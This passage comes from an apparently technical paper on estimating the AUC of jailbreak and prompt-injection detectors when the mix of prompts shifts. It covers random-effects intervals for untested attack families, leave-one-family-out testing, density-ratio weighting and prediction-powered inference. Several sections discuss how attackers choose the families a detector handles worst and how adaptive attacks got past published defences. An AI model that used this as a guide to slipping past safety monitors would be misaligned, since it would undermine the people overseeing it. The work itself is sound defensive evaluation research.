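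A change in the mix of examples can also bring a scorer's AUC close to chance, even if the scorer makes no mistakes about what it checks. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studies scorers that check one of two conditions a model's output must meet. As training improved the model, nearly all of its remaining failures met the checked condition and broke the other one. A perfect checker gives these failures the same score as successes, so each pair of such a failure and a success counts as one half in the AUC. On one task, the perfect checker's AUC fell from 0.833 to 0.515. A jailbreak detector's AUC would fall in the same way if attackers stopped using the methods it catches.

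In practice, the ratio of harmful to benign prompts rarely changes by itself. Stern (2021), in *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models*, considers a model that knows each person's exact risk of disease. Its AUC is 0.668 if risks are spread evenly between 0 and 2%, and 0.507 if they are spread evenly between 49% and 51%. The two populations differ both in how common the disease is and in how the sick differ from the healthy. Prompts on which reviewers disagree behave like people with intermediate risks, so if they become more common, the make-up of both classes changes.

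Readers can't calculate the AUC for a new mix from a published overall AUC alone. Suppose we know only that the AUC is 0.943 and that 20% of the attacks are hard. The AUC for the hard attacks could be anywhere from (0.943 − 0.8)/0.2, or about 0.72, if the detector ranked every easy attack perfectly, up to 1. If evaluators publish the AUC for every family and source, with the number of prompts in each, readers can calculate the AUC for their own mix.

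### Groups that contain both classes

Attack families contain only harmful prompts, but topics and languages usually contain both classes. A change in one topic's share then changes both sets of shares at once. If topic k makes up a share gₖ of traffic and a fraction πₖ of its prompts are harmful, then

pₖ = gₖπₖ / Σgπ and qₖ = gₖ(1 − πₖ) / Σg(1 − π).

The formula gives the population AUC, which also counts pairs from different topics. Suppose traffic covers three equally common topics, each half harmful. A detector ranks every prompt correctly within its topic, but scores all chemistry prompts above all coding prompts and all coding prompts above all cooking prompts. A third of the pairs come from a single topic, and all of these are in the right order. Only half of the pairs from different topics are, so the overall AUC is 0.667. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions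 for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) separates the two kinds of pairs to find such problems.

A detector can therefore beat another on every topic and still lose on a mixture of them. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, looked for such reversals among 35 scores meant to predict when a language model's answer is wrong. They split 11,019 answers from four tasks into two halves. In the second half, one score beat another on all four tasks in 239 comparisons, and 66 of these reversed under some mixture.

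Two results limit how much to conclude from this. Of the 62 reversals found in the first half, only 13 held up in the second half under all three definitions of a correct answer. When Movahhedrad and colleagues replaced each score by its rank within its task, all 66 reversals disappeared. An operator who knows each prompt's topic could similarly rank a safety classifier's scores within each topic, but this changes the detector and can discard information about which topics are more dangerous.

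### An interval for a stated mix

We adapt DeLong's method to compute a confidence interval for the AUC under a new mix of prompts. Let p′ᵢ and q′ⱼ be the shares in the target population.

1. For each harmful prompt, compute a separate placement value against each benign source, and average these with the weights q′ⱼ.
2. For each benign prompt, do the same against each attack family with the weights p′ᵢ.
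3. Compute the variance vᵢ of the averaged values within each attack family, and the variance wⱼ within each benign source.
4. Combine them:

Var ≈ Σᵢ p′ᵢ² vᵢ/mᵢ + Σⱼ q′ⱼ² wⱼ/nⱼ,

where mᵢ and nⱼ are the numbers of prompts in the test set. A bootstrap that resamples within each family and source, and combines the resampled AUCs with the target shares, estimates the same uncertainty. If a family consists of a few templates, we resample whole templates. When the target differs in more ways than a few group shares can express, we can weight individual prompts instead.

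For the detector above, with 400 easy and 100 hard prompts in each class, the new mix gives the following variance.

| Group | Prompts tested | Share in test set | Share in target | Contribution to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy attacks | 400 | 80% | 30% | 0.000003 |
| Hard attacks | 100 | 20% | 70% | 0.000220 |
| Easy benign | 400 | 80% | 40% | 0.000006 |
| Hard benign | 100 | 20% | 60% | 0.000180 |

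The standard error is 0.020, three times that of the original AUC, and the interval around 0.826 runs from 0.786 to 0.865. The 200 hard prompts contribute 98% of the variance, so testing more easy ones would barely narrow the interval. The best design makes each group's size proportional to its target share times the standard deviation of its averaged placement values. Here that is about 409 hard and 91 easy attacks, and 369 hard and 131 easy benign prompts. With the same total of 1,000 prompts, this design would reduce the standard error to 0.0115.

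The standard errors of the four AUCs in the first table cannot be combined as if the AUCs were independent, because both attack families are compared with the same benign prompts. If the sampled hard benign prompts happen to be unusually hard, the AUCs of both families fall. We can calculate this covariance from the benign prompts' placement values against each family, as for two classifiers tested on the same prompts. Shared harmful prompts create covariance in the same way. In the example, shared benign prompts add 0.000055 to the variance and shared harmful prompts add 0.000084. Without these terms, the standard error would be 0.016 and the interval would be a fifth too short. The four steps include these terms automatically because they average each prompt's placement values before computing any variance.

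In computing the interval, we also assumed that we know the target shares. Suppose we estimated them from 100 recent attacks and 100 recent benign prompts. Against the new benign mix, the AUC is 0.932 for easy attacks and 0.780 for hard ones, so an error of 0.05 in the share of hard attacks changes the overall AUC by 0.0076. Including the uncertainty in the shares for both classes raises the standard error to 0.023.

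Someone who picks a mix after seeing the results needs a wider interval. One way to get it is to replace 1.96 with 2.50 in the intervals for the four AUCs, so that all four hold simultaneously. The AUC for any mix is a weighted average of the four, so the same weighted average of their limits gives an interval for it. For the mix above, this interval is 0.767 to 0.885. Movahhedrad and colleagues derive simultaneous limits for comparing two scores without a normal approximation, but these require far more data. In their simulation, one score was 0.042 worse than the other in an even mix of three groups. The limits never established that it was worse when each group had 2,000 items, but always did with 32,000.

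If attackers can choose any mix of the known families and users can send any mix of the known benign prompts, the lowest possible AUC is the smallest entry in the table, which is 0.70 here.

### Attack families nobody has tested

No choice of weights can represent a family that is absent from the test set. We can, however, see how much the AUC has varied between known families and assume that new ones will vary in the same way. The random-effects model, which medical researchers use to combine studies from different hospitals, has two levels:

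Âᵢ = Aᵢ + eᵢ and Aᵢ = μ + uᵢ.

Here Aᵢ is the true AUC of family i, and eᵢ is the error from testing a limited number of its prompts. The average over the whole population of families is μ, and uᵢ is the family's own deviation from it, with standard deviation τ. An interval for μ and an interval for the next family's AUC are then very different things:

- confidence interval for the average: μ̂ ± t × SE
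- prediction interval for the next family: μ̂ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of μ̂, and t comes from the t distribution. As we test more families, SE shrinks toward zero but τ does not.

Tehabsim and colleagues report the AUC of the detector MTK for each of twelve attack families. On the language model Llama-2 these range from 0.895 to 0.981, with a mean of 0.935 and a standard deviation of 0.026. The simplest analysis gives every family equal weight and uses 0.026 for τ. SE is then 0.026/√12 = 0.0075, and t is 2.20 with 11 degrees of freedom. The interval for the average runs from 0.918 to 0.952, and the prediction interval for the next family from 0.875 to 0.995. (*Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026) uses two fewer degrees of freedom than the number of studies for its prediction interval, which would barely change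 this one.)

These figures are rough for three reasons. First, part of the spread is sampling error, especially because one family has only 19 prompts. If we subtract the average sampling variance of the harmful prompts, τ falls to 0.022 assuming normal scores with equal spread, and to 0.016 under the Hanley–McNeil formula. The prediction interval for the true AUC narrows to 0.883–0.987 in the first case and 0.896–0.975 in the second.

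Second, errors in the benign sample shift all twelve AUCs in the same direction, so the spread between families does not reflect them. With 500 benign prompts, allowing for these errors would widen the interval for the average to about 0.915–0.955.

The third problem, skewness, matters most. On the logit scale, the same simple calculation gives a prediction interval from 0.827 to 0.981. The lower limit drops by almost 0.05 because a family's AUC can fall much further below 0.935 than it can rise above it. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, a review of 34 reports, shows the same asymmetry. Its pooled AUC was 0.913, with a confidence interval from 0.887 to 0.933 and a prediction interval from 0.660 to 0.983.

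We can check these prediction intervals against SAA-850, which combines the SAA attack with 850 different requests. The plain interval contains MTK's AUC on this set for Llama-2 and Mistral, but not for Llama-3 or Vicuna. On Llama-3 the AUC was 0.851, below the lower limit of 0.909, and on Vicuna it was 0.745, below 0.798. The logit interval excludes the AUC only on Llama-3, where its lower limit is 0.868. This is a harsh test because SAA already had the lowest or second-lowest AUC of the twelve families on both Llama-3 and Vicuna. However, the intervals failed here on an attack that was already among those families, not on a new one.

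There is much more evidence from medicine about how models perform in new settings. *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model* (Van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,603 external tests of 469 models that predict the course of heart and vascular disease. One of them, CRUSADE, had an AUC of 0.82 in its first external test, with a confidence interval from 0.77 to 0.87. After nine tests, its average AUC was 0.69, with a confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.76, entirely below the first interval. The prediction interval for its AUC at a tenth hospital was 0.50 to 0.89.

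Half of the 469 models had only one external test, which is not enough to estimate τ. With two or three tests, the standard methods often estimate it as exactly zero, because sampling error alone could explain the differences, and the prediction interval is then far too narrow. Van Leeuwen and colleagues instead estimated how τ varies across all the models, with a mean of 0.055, and used that distribution as a prior for each one. This brought coverage close to 95%. A developer who has tested a jailbreak detector on only three families could borrow a value of τ in the same way. For MTK, the standard deviation between families, including sampling error, was 0.026, 0.023, 0.037 and 0.049 on the four language models. Without a borrowed value, the prediction interval for three families uses a t of 4.30 and extends five standard deviations either side of the mean.

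### When attackers choose the method

The random-effects model assumes that families are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results we have no reason to expect the next family to be harder than the earlier ones. This is roughly true of hospitals, since nobody selects a hospital to make a prediction model fail, but attackers do select their methods to make detectors fail.

Suppose the AUCs for new families vary like those for the twelve on Llama-2, but an attacker can try 50 families and keep the one with the lowest AUC. By the same calculation as for the best of 50 random seeds, that AUC is on average 2.25 standard deviations below the mean, or 0.876, which is at the lower edge of the plain prediction interval.

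The lower tail can also be much longer than a normal distribution suggests. A linear probe that Tehabsim and colleagues trained on Llama-3 had a mean AUC of 0.938 over the twelve families. Its AUC on SAA was only 0.586, so the other eleven averaged 0.970. Someone who had tested only those eleven would have had little reason to expect an AUC that low.

Known families are not independent draws either. Three of the twelve use the same kind of persuasive paraphrase, each written by a different language model, and two others let an attacking model refine its prompt repeatedly. Counting these as five separate families overstates the variety of attacks in the test set.

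The model does not cover attackers who optimise prompts against the detector itself. Tehabsim and colleagues tested only published jailbreaks by attackers who do not adapt to the detector. Fomin cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who got past twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with attacks designed for each one. A prediction interval therefore applies to the next published jailbreak family that was not designed against this detector, and its lower limit is optimistic for a determined attacker.

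### Leaving one family out

A prediction from known families is also optimistic if the detector trained on them. Leave-one-family-out evaluation removes this advantage:

1. Remove one attack family from the training data.
2. Train the detector on the rest.
3. Compute the AUC of the missing family against benign prompts that were also absent from training.
4. Repeat for every family.

The benign prompts in the third step matter as much as the attacks. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) used this design with seven attack families, and held out the benign sessions from the same computers as the held-out attacks. Otherwise a detector could do well by recognising the computer. The study reports the mean AUC over the seven folds with the average of their bootstrap standard errors. This average reflects how precisely each fold estimates its own family's AUC,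 but not how much the AUC differs between families. To get a margin of error for an eighth family, we would multiply the standard deviation of the seven AUCs by 2.62, which again assumes exchangeable families and roughly normal AUCs.

The drop that Fomin found after leaving out whole datasets also appeared with probes on three other language models. In the cross-validation column, the test prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts.

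| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

One likely reason is that the probes partly learn to recognise datasets. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only one class, so recognising one of these is enough to predict the label. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset with up to 96.6% accuracy. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the datasets, and none closed the gap.

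The loss also affects benign prompts. The Llama probe correctly passed 99.2% of Enron emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 82.6% when it included none.

How much data to leave out of training is a matter of judgement. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain plain harmful requests, so training a probe on one partly prepares it for the other. When Fomin left out whole categories instead of single datasets, accuracy on these requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, and the pooled AUC fell by a further 2.8 points. The larger gap from leaving out categories is a better guide to how a probe will handle a new kind of attack, while the gap from leaving out single datasets is better for a new collection of a familiar kind.

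A dataset with only one class has no AUC of its own, so Fomin pooled scores from different probes. We could avoid pooling by leaving out one attack dataset and one benign dataset together. A single probe then scores both, and its AUC on the pair is one entry Aᵢⱼ of the mixture formula. With six purely malicious and five purely benign datasets, this means training 30 probes, which takes little compute for linear probes but a lot for large fine-tuned classifiers.

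Outsiders cannot retrain a finished guardrail, so they have to test it on newly written prompts instead. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared accuracy on 1,300 public benchmark prompts with accuracy on 145 prompts written for the study. Every model was less accurate on the new prompts, and the smallest drop was 6.5 percentage points, for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. An accuracy of 80% measured on 145 prompts has a 95% confidence interval of about 6.5 points either side, so chance could explain much of that drop.

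A detector can do poorly on new data without having memorised the old data. *GuardNet* (2026) tested detectors on 200 JailbreakBench prompts that were new to all of them. The top-ranked model had an AUC of 0.839, and the Hanley–McNeil formula gives an interval of roughly 0.78 to 0.90 if half of the prompts are harmful. A smaller detector from the company ProtectAI had a perfect F1 score on a public benchmark and an F1 of zero on the new prompts, which *GuardNet* takes as evidence of memorisation. But Fomin found that ProtectAI's detector caught 73.6% of jailbreaks and none of the plain harmful requests, because its makers trained it to find prompt injection. JailbreakBench's harmful prompts are plain requests, so the detector may have failed because it was not built to find them. An F1 of zero also depends on the threshold, and the detector might still rank the prompts better than chance.

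### Reporting the worst family

Attackers can choose the kind of attack a detector handles worst, so some researchers report the lowest AUC over attack families as well as the average. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this for five attacks on models that accept images. One older detector, MirrorCheck, had an AUC of 0.920 against one attack and between 0.360 and 0.512 against the other four. It did worse than chance against three of the five attacks, even though its average AUC of 0.546 was slightly better than chance.

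The lowest estimate tends to be too low, because chance partly determines which family comes out lowest. If twelve families all had a true AUC of 0.935 and 40 prompts each, the lowest estimate would be about 0.905 on average. To get a lower confidence limit for the worst family, we compute a one-sided 95% lower limit for every family and take the smallest. This needs no correction for looking at twelve families, because the result can exceed the worst family's true AUC only if that family's own limit does. For MTK on Llama-2 with 500 benign prompts, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a limit of 0.864. This limit comes from a family with an estimated AUC of 0.916 but only 37 prompts, so testing more prompts from that family would be the quickest way to raise it.

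If families are exchangeable, a thirteenth family has a 1 in 13 chance (7.7%) of having a lower AUC than all of the first twelve, because each of the 13 is equally likely to be the worst. This calculation ignores sampling error but doesn't assume a normal distribution. Starting with 19 families instead of twelve would lower the chance to 5%. A low AUC doesn't translate directly into missed attacks, since a family's detection rate depends on the threshold.

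## Estimating the AUC in a population with few or no labels

Re-mixing known attack families by their shares works when changes in a few group shares account for the whole shift. Often, though, a safety team has only a benchmark of labelled prompts and an unlabelled log of recent traffic. The benchmark's population is the source, and the traffic is the target. *Estimating the area under the ROC curve when transporting a prediction model* (Li, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2023) develops methods for this situation. *An Estimand-Focused Approach for AUC Generalization and Cross-Study Benchmarking* (Liu, Mao and Wang, 2025) recommends naming the target population before computing anything.

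Most of these methods assume covariate shift, meaning that a given prompt is as likely to be harmful in the target population as in the source. They use the labelled prompts to estimate which kinds of prompt are harmful, and the unlabelled ones to estimate how common each kind is in the target.

### Weighting prompts by their density ratio

The density ratio of a prompt compares how common it is in the two populations:

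w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x).

A kind of prompt that makes up 2% of the source and 6% of the target has a weight of 3. A pair of prompts counts in proportion to the product of its two weights, so the AUC in the target is

Â_w = Σ wᵢwⱼ I(sᵢ > sⱼ) / Σ wᵢwⱼ,

where the sums run over all harmful prompts i and benign prompts j in the source, and I is 1 for a correctly ordered pair, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. In the nine-prompt test set, suppose prompts like the harmful one at 0.4 are three times as common in the target, relative to the others. Its weight is 3, the others have weight 1, and the AUC falls from 0.90 to (1 + 1 + 1 + 3 × 0.6)/6 = 0.80.

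Nobody can count how often each possible text occurs, so we have to estimate the density ratio indirectly. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) uses a second classifier, which learns to tell source prompts from target prompts and needs no harmfulness labels. If it trains on equal numbers of both and gives a prompt an 80% chance of coming from the target, the odds are 4 to 1 and the weight is 4. Unequal numbers multiply every weight by the same constant, which cancels in the formula. However, the probabilities must be accurate, because a classifier that ranks prompts well can still give badly wrong weights. According to *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance* (2022), reweighting can perform poorly when the density ratio is badly estimated.

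Every kind of prompt in the target must also occur in the source, because weighting cannot represent an attack method that the benchmark lacks. If one is missing, the weighted AUC describes only the part of the traffic that the benchmark covers, and the weights of the labelled prompts may still look normal. The sign of a gap is that the second classifier assigns some target prompts to the target with near certainty. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues, 2024) combines several labelled sources, so each kind of prompt only has to occur in at least one of them.

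This condition is hard to meet for text. Fomin found that a classifier can often identify which dataset a prompt came from, so benchmarks and traffic may barely overlap once the features are detailed enough. Coarser features, such as topic and length, improve the overlap but make covariate shift less plausible. Two chemistry questions of equal length can differ greatly in how likely they are to be harmful, and the mix of such questions may differ between benchmarks and traffic.

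### What the weights cost

Unequal weights waste data. The effective sample size of a weighted sample is

(Σw)² / Σw².

Suppose 90 of 100 harmful prompts have a weight of 0.5 and the other 10 have a weight of 5.5. The weights sum to 100 and their squares sum to 325, so the effective sample size is 10,000/325, or about 31. The harmful prompts' contribution to the standard error is then about 1.8 times as large as it would be with 100 equally weighted prompts. The 10 heavily weighted prompts carry 55% of the total weight, and if they all come from one template, the sample provides even less information than 31 equally weighted prompts would.

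This figure is only a guide, because it ignores the scores. To calculate the variance, we compute each prompt's placement value with the other class weighted, and then

Var(Â_w) ≈ Σ wᵢ²(vᵢ − Â_w)² / (Σwᵢ)² + Σ wⱼ²(vⱼ − Â_w)² / (Σwⱼ)²,

with the first term for harmful prompts and the second for benign ones. In the reweighted nine-prompt example, the terms are 0.0133 and 0.0120, which gives a standard error of 0.159. With equal weights the same formula gives 0.102. (It omits DeLong's small-sample correction, which raised that figure to 0.117.)

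Capping the largest weights narrows the interval, but it moves the estimate back toward the source AUC. An evaluator who caps weights should therefore report the result for several caps.

### Predicting the missing labels

We can also leave the source prompts unweighted and use them to train an outcome model, which predicts the probability m(x) that a prompt is harmful. Applied to the target, it gives each unlabelled prompt a fractional label. The estimate is

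Â_out = Σ m(xᵢ)(1 − m(xⱼ)) I(sᵢ > sⱼ) / Σ m(xᵢ)(1 − m(xⱼ)),

summed over all ordered pairs of different target prompts. Each pair counts in proportion to the chance that the first prompt is harmful and the second benign. For three prompts with detector scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 and predicted probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the correctly ordered pairs contribute 1.57 and the others 0.17, so the AUC is 1.57/1.74 = 0.90.

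The outcome model avoids extreme weights, but any error in its probabilities goes straight into the AUC. The doubly robust estimator combines both approaches. Steingrimsson and colleagues write its numerator and its denominator as a sum of three parts:

1. the weighted sum over source pairs, using the human labels
2. plus the sum over target pairs, using predicted labels
3. minus the weighted sum over source pairs, using predicted labels.

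If the weights are correct, the second and third parts cancel on average and leave the weighted estimator. If the outcome model is correct, the first and third cancel and leave the outcome-model estimator. So one correct model is enough in a large sample, and we don't need to know which one. The cancellation requires the source weights to sum to the number of target prompts, so we must keep the constant that dropped out of the simple weighted estimator.

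The combination also helps when both models are slightly wrong, which is always the case. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift*, by Shi, Liu and Zhou, shows that the remaining bias for averages of this kind is the mean product of the two models' errors. If each model is off by about 10%, the bias is on the order of 1%.

A confidence interval must account for the uncertainty from estimating these models. With simple models, we can resample the source and the target separately, refit both models in every resample and recompute the AUC. Resampling only the final weighted scores would treat the weights as known. This can make the interval too narrow, or too wide if estimating the weights reduces the variance of the final estimate. Flexible models, such as neural networks, also need cross-fitting, in which we train them on some folds of the data and apply them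 only to the fold left out, so that no prompt influences its own prediction.

### Prediction-powered inference

The position is much better if people have labelled a few of the target prompts. A language model can then label all of them cheaply, and the human labels show how far to trust it. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. It originally covered quantities such as means and regression coefficients, and Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, extend it to the TPR, the FPR and the AUC. All three estimators have the form

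θ̂ = θ̂_human + ω(θ̂_model, all − θ̂_model, labelled).

The first term is the ordinary estimate from the human-labelled prompts. The bracket compares two estimates based on the model's labels, one from all prompts and one from only the human-labelled prompts.

Suppose 400 human-labelled prompts give an AUC of 0.91. With the model's labels, the same 400 prompts give 0.95 and all 40,400 prompts give 0.93, which suggests that the 400 were slightly easier than the rest. With ω = 0.8, the estimate becomes 0.91 + 0.8 × (0.93 − 0.95) = 0.894. If the model wrongly labels every chemistry question as harmful, the same error enters both AUCs in the bracket, so the bias cancels.

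The best ω depends on how closely the two kinds of label agree about each prompt's influence on the estimate. For the AUC, a prompt's influence is its placement value minus the AUC, divided by its class's share of the prompts. If r is the correlation between influences computed with human and with model labels, and there are n labelled and N unlabelled prompts, the variance is multiplied by

1 − r² / (1 + n/N).

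With r = 0.8 and 100 unlabelled prompts for each labelled one, the standard error falls by 40%, the same reduction as having people label 2.7 times as many prompts. With r = 0.5 it falls by only 13%. In large samples the method is never worse than using the human labels alone, even if the model's labels are random noise.

Model-made labels that are just noise don't improve the AUC estimate, as one would expect. But Zou and colleagues found in simulations that such labels improved the estimates of the TPR and FPR, because the unlabelled data provide the share of all items that score above the threshold. They also show that the detector's own score can serve as the model-made label if it lies between 0 and 1, so the method doesn't strictly require a second model.

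So far, we have assumed that the labelled prompts are a random sample of the target population. Evaluators often choose them unevenly, for instance by sending more high-scoring prompts to reviewers. Let π(x) be the probability that prompt x receives a human label. The appropriate weights for the labelled prompts depend on which population's AUC we want to estimate.

| Population of interest | Weight on human-labelled prompts, in both estimates | Weight on all prompts, with model labels |
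|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1/π | 1 |
| Prompts without a human label | (1 − π)/π | 1 − π |
| Prompts with a human label | 1 | π |

The first row suits a company that wants the AUC for all its traffic. The second row suits a company that has labelled an old benchmark and wants the AUC for new traffic. The weights in this row are again the density ratio, up to a constant. The third row improves the AUC estimate for the benchmark itself.

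Among prompts with the same features, whether a prompt receives a label must not depend on whether it is harmful, and every prompt must have some chance of receiving one. A team that reviews only flagged prompts breaks the second condition, because the attacks its detector missed never reach a reviewer. Weighting the labeled prompts cannot correct for those missing attacks.

Zou and colleagues ran 2,500 simulations with 1,000 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled items, and another 2,500 with 50,000 items whose chance of receiving a label varied from 20% to 80%. Coverage was close to the intended level in both sets of simulations. These samples are large, and the theory behind the intervals also assumes large samples, so the earlier warnings about having only a handful of harmful prompts still apply.

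Another test of the method used density to distinguish red wine from white. People would have labelled 20% or 30% of the bottles, depending on quality.

| Labels used | AUC | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The labelled bottles only | 0.790 | 0.0153 |
| The same, plus model predictions for every bottle | 0.772 | 0.0082 |
| True labels for every bottle | 0.775 | 0.0069 |

The predictions almost halved the standard error, but the model that made them used every chemical measurement and had an AUC of 0.996. A language model that judges subtle jailbreaks will usually agree less closely with human reviewers, so it will reduce the standard error by less.

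### Detectors trained on model-made labels

A developer can also use a language model's labels earlier, to train the detector, and keep the few human labels for testing. Shi, Liu and Zhou study this case with three separate samples: a small one with human labels, a larger one with model labels and an unlabelled one from the target population. Each labelled sample may differ from the target in its own way.

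The goal is to estimate the AUC of the ideal score that unlimited model-labelled data would produce, so the estimate needs two corrections. The first uses the outcome model's errors on the human-labelled sample, weighted toward the target population, as in the doubly robust estimator. The second uses the detector's errors in predicting the model-made labels in the same way. For a TPR or FPR, only errors near the threshold matter, because errors elsewhere cannot change which items the detector flags. An AUC uses errors along the whole scale, so its second correction is more stable.

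In simulations with 4,000 human-labelled, 16,000 model-labelled and 80,000 target items, intervals without either correction covered the true value only 10% to 30% of the time. With both corrections, coverage was between 92.6% and 95.6%. These ranges include results for the AUC, the TPR at a fixed threshold and the TPR at an FPR of 10%.

The method's first real test used Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and choose the better one. The score predicts the human choice but was trained on language-model judges' verdicts. Shi, Liu and Zhou used 2,816 early comparisons with human labels, 3,590 later ones with judges' labels, and 1,499 still later ones as the target, whose labels they hid. The method estimated the target AUC at 0.848, with a 95% interval from 0.814 to 0.881. The estimate was about 0.797 without corrections and about 0.825 with only the human-label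 correction.

When Shi, Liu and Zhou revealed the hidden human choices, two fitted versions of the score had AUCs of 0.810 and 0.812. Both values lie just below the interval, and both simpler estimates were closer to them. The comparison is only a rough test, because a score fitted to 3,590 comparisons should do somewhat worse than the ideal one, and the revealed AUCs have their own standard error of about 0.011. Shi, Liu and Zhou read the result as confirming that the score still ranks later comparisons well, but it does not confirm that the corrections improved the estimate.

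A second test, on Californian census records, is more encouraging. The score was trained on guesses by the language model Gemini 3.5 Flash and predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. With 447 true labels and 552 guesses, the estimated AUC was 0.707 uncorrected, 0.838 half-corrected and 0.866 fully corrected. The interval for the fully corrected estimate, 0.822 to 0.911, contains the revealed AUC of 0.855.

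A company with a finished detector usually wants to know the AUC of that detector, not of an ideal version of it. In that case the detector's weights are fixed, so the second correction is unnecessary and the doubly robust estimator is enough.

### When groups and classes shift together

Covariate shift assumes that the probability of an input being harmful, given its features, stays the same, but safety teams should expect it to change. Suppose a tenth of the chemistry questions in the source are harmful, and attackers then send many more harmful ones. A chemistry question with given features becomes more likely to be harmful, unless the features perfectly separate harmful questions from benign ones.

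Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*, allow for this. They assume that items of one group and one class, such as harmful chemistry questions, look the same in both populations, while the frequency of each combination may change. The weight of a labelled item then depends on its group g and its class y:

w = exp(α_y + β_y g).

Statisticians call this exponential tilting. If both β values are zero, only the overall class proportions change, and the AUC stays the same.

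The target has no labels, so the method infers the change in class frequencies from the other features. If harmful chemistry questions tend to be longer than benign ones, an increase in long questions is evidence that a larger share of chemistry questions are harmful. The method first fits a model of harmfulness to the source. It then finds the α and β values that best explain how the unlabelled target items differ from the source items, and uses the model and these values to estimate each target item's probability of being harmful. These probabilities replace m(x) in the outcome-model formula. If harmful and benign items look alike within every group, the method cannot determine the tilt from the data.

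In Cheng and colleagues' simulations, the four combinations of group and class made up 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% of the source data, and 50%, 10%, 10% and 30% of the target data. For a fixed classifier, the reported errors imply a true target AUC of about 0.58. An analysis that ignored the shift gave about 0.85, and its confidence intervals never contained the true AUC.

| Labelled source items and target items | Coverage with tilting | Interval length with tilting | Interval length with target labels |
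|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of each | 92.0% | 0.227 | 0.101 |
| 2,000 of each | 93.6% | 0.115 | 0.050 |

The last column shows how much precision is lost without target labels. Because interval length shrinks with the square root of the sample size, about 100 labelled target items would have given an interval as short as the one from 500 labelled source items and 500 unlabelled target items. The simulation was also favourable to tilting, because its models had the correct form.

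### Calibrated scores in place of labels

Some monitoring methods estimate performance in the target population from the detector's own scores. The scores must be calibrated, which means that 70% of the prompts scoring 0.7 are harmful, and likewise for every other value. In *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025) add up calibrated scores to estimate how many flagged items are truly positive and how many positives the classifier missed. The scores also give a probability distribution for each count, which yields an interval for accuracy, precision, the TPR or the F1 score.

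The guarantee holds only under perfect calibration, and when harmful prompts are rare, small calibration errors can cause large errors in the estimates. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 prompts with an average score of 0.8 and passes 99,000 with an average score of 0.002. The expected counts are 800 detected attacks and 198 missed ones, which gives a TPR of 80%. If 0.4% of the passed prompts are actually harmful instead of 0.2%, the detector misses 396 attacks and the TPR is 67%. The interval would not reflect this error, because it is computed as if the scores were the true probabilities.

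A score that is calibrated in the source population is often miscalibrated in the target, even under covariate shift. In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024) therefore recalibrate the score with density-ratio weights, and they apply the method to the AUC as well. They tested 959 combinations of model and census dataset, comparing the estimated AUC with the real one in batches of 2,000 people. The table gives the average error, measured in standard errors of a batch's AUC. Random variation between batches would produce an average error of about 0.8 even if performance never changed.

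| Estimate of the batch's AUC | Average error |
|---|---|
| The old test-set AUC | 1.45 |
| Calibrated scores | 1.07 |
| Density-ratio weighting | 1.06 |
| Scores recalibrated with density-ratio weights | 0.99 |

Recalibration thus removed most of the avoidable error, but it does not produce a confidence interval for the AUC. Białek and colleagues, some of whom work for the monitoring company NannyML, also say the method works best with few features. Census records have few columns, while a prompt's text is far more complex.

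A more basic objection for jailbreak detection is that the estimated AUC can never fall below 0.5, however badly the detector performs, if the probability of harm is calculated from the detector's score alone and rises with it. If a new attack makes the detector score harmful prompts at 0.01, the method counts 99% of them as benign and correctly ranked below the detected attacks. The estimated AUC will then be very high, even though the detector is confidently wrong about these prompts.

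### A change in what counts as harmful

Estimates that use no target labels learn from the source how prompts relate to labels, so they can be wrong if this relationship has changed. Suppose the nine prompts are the target, and a new content policy classifies the benign prompt with score 0.3 as harmful. There are now five harmful and four benign prompts, and 16 of the 20 pairs are in the right order, so the AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.80. The texts and scores are the same, so a method that uses only these from the target must give the same estimate under both policies.

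Attackers can also change the link between features and labels, even when the policy stays the same. Kivimäki and colleagues note that this link typically changes in adversarial settings such as fraud detection. If attackers learn to phrase harmful requests like ordinary fiction prompts, a prompt with those features becomes more likely to be harmful, although the features themselves look familiar.

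Collecting more unlabelled traffic would not reveal the change. With several labelled sources, we can at least check whether the relationship is the same in all of them. A difference would be a clear warning that the relationship may not hold in future traffic, but agreement among old benchmarks is only weak evidence that it will.

### Bounds for a violation of a given size

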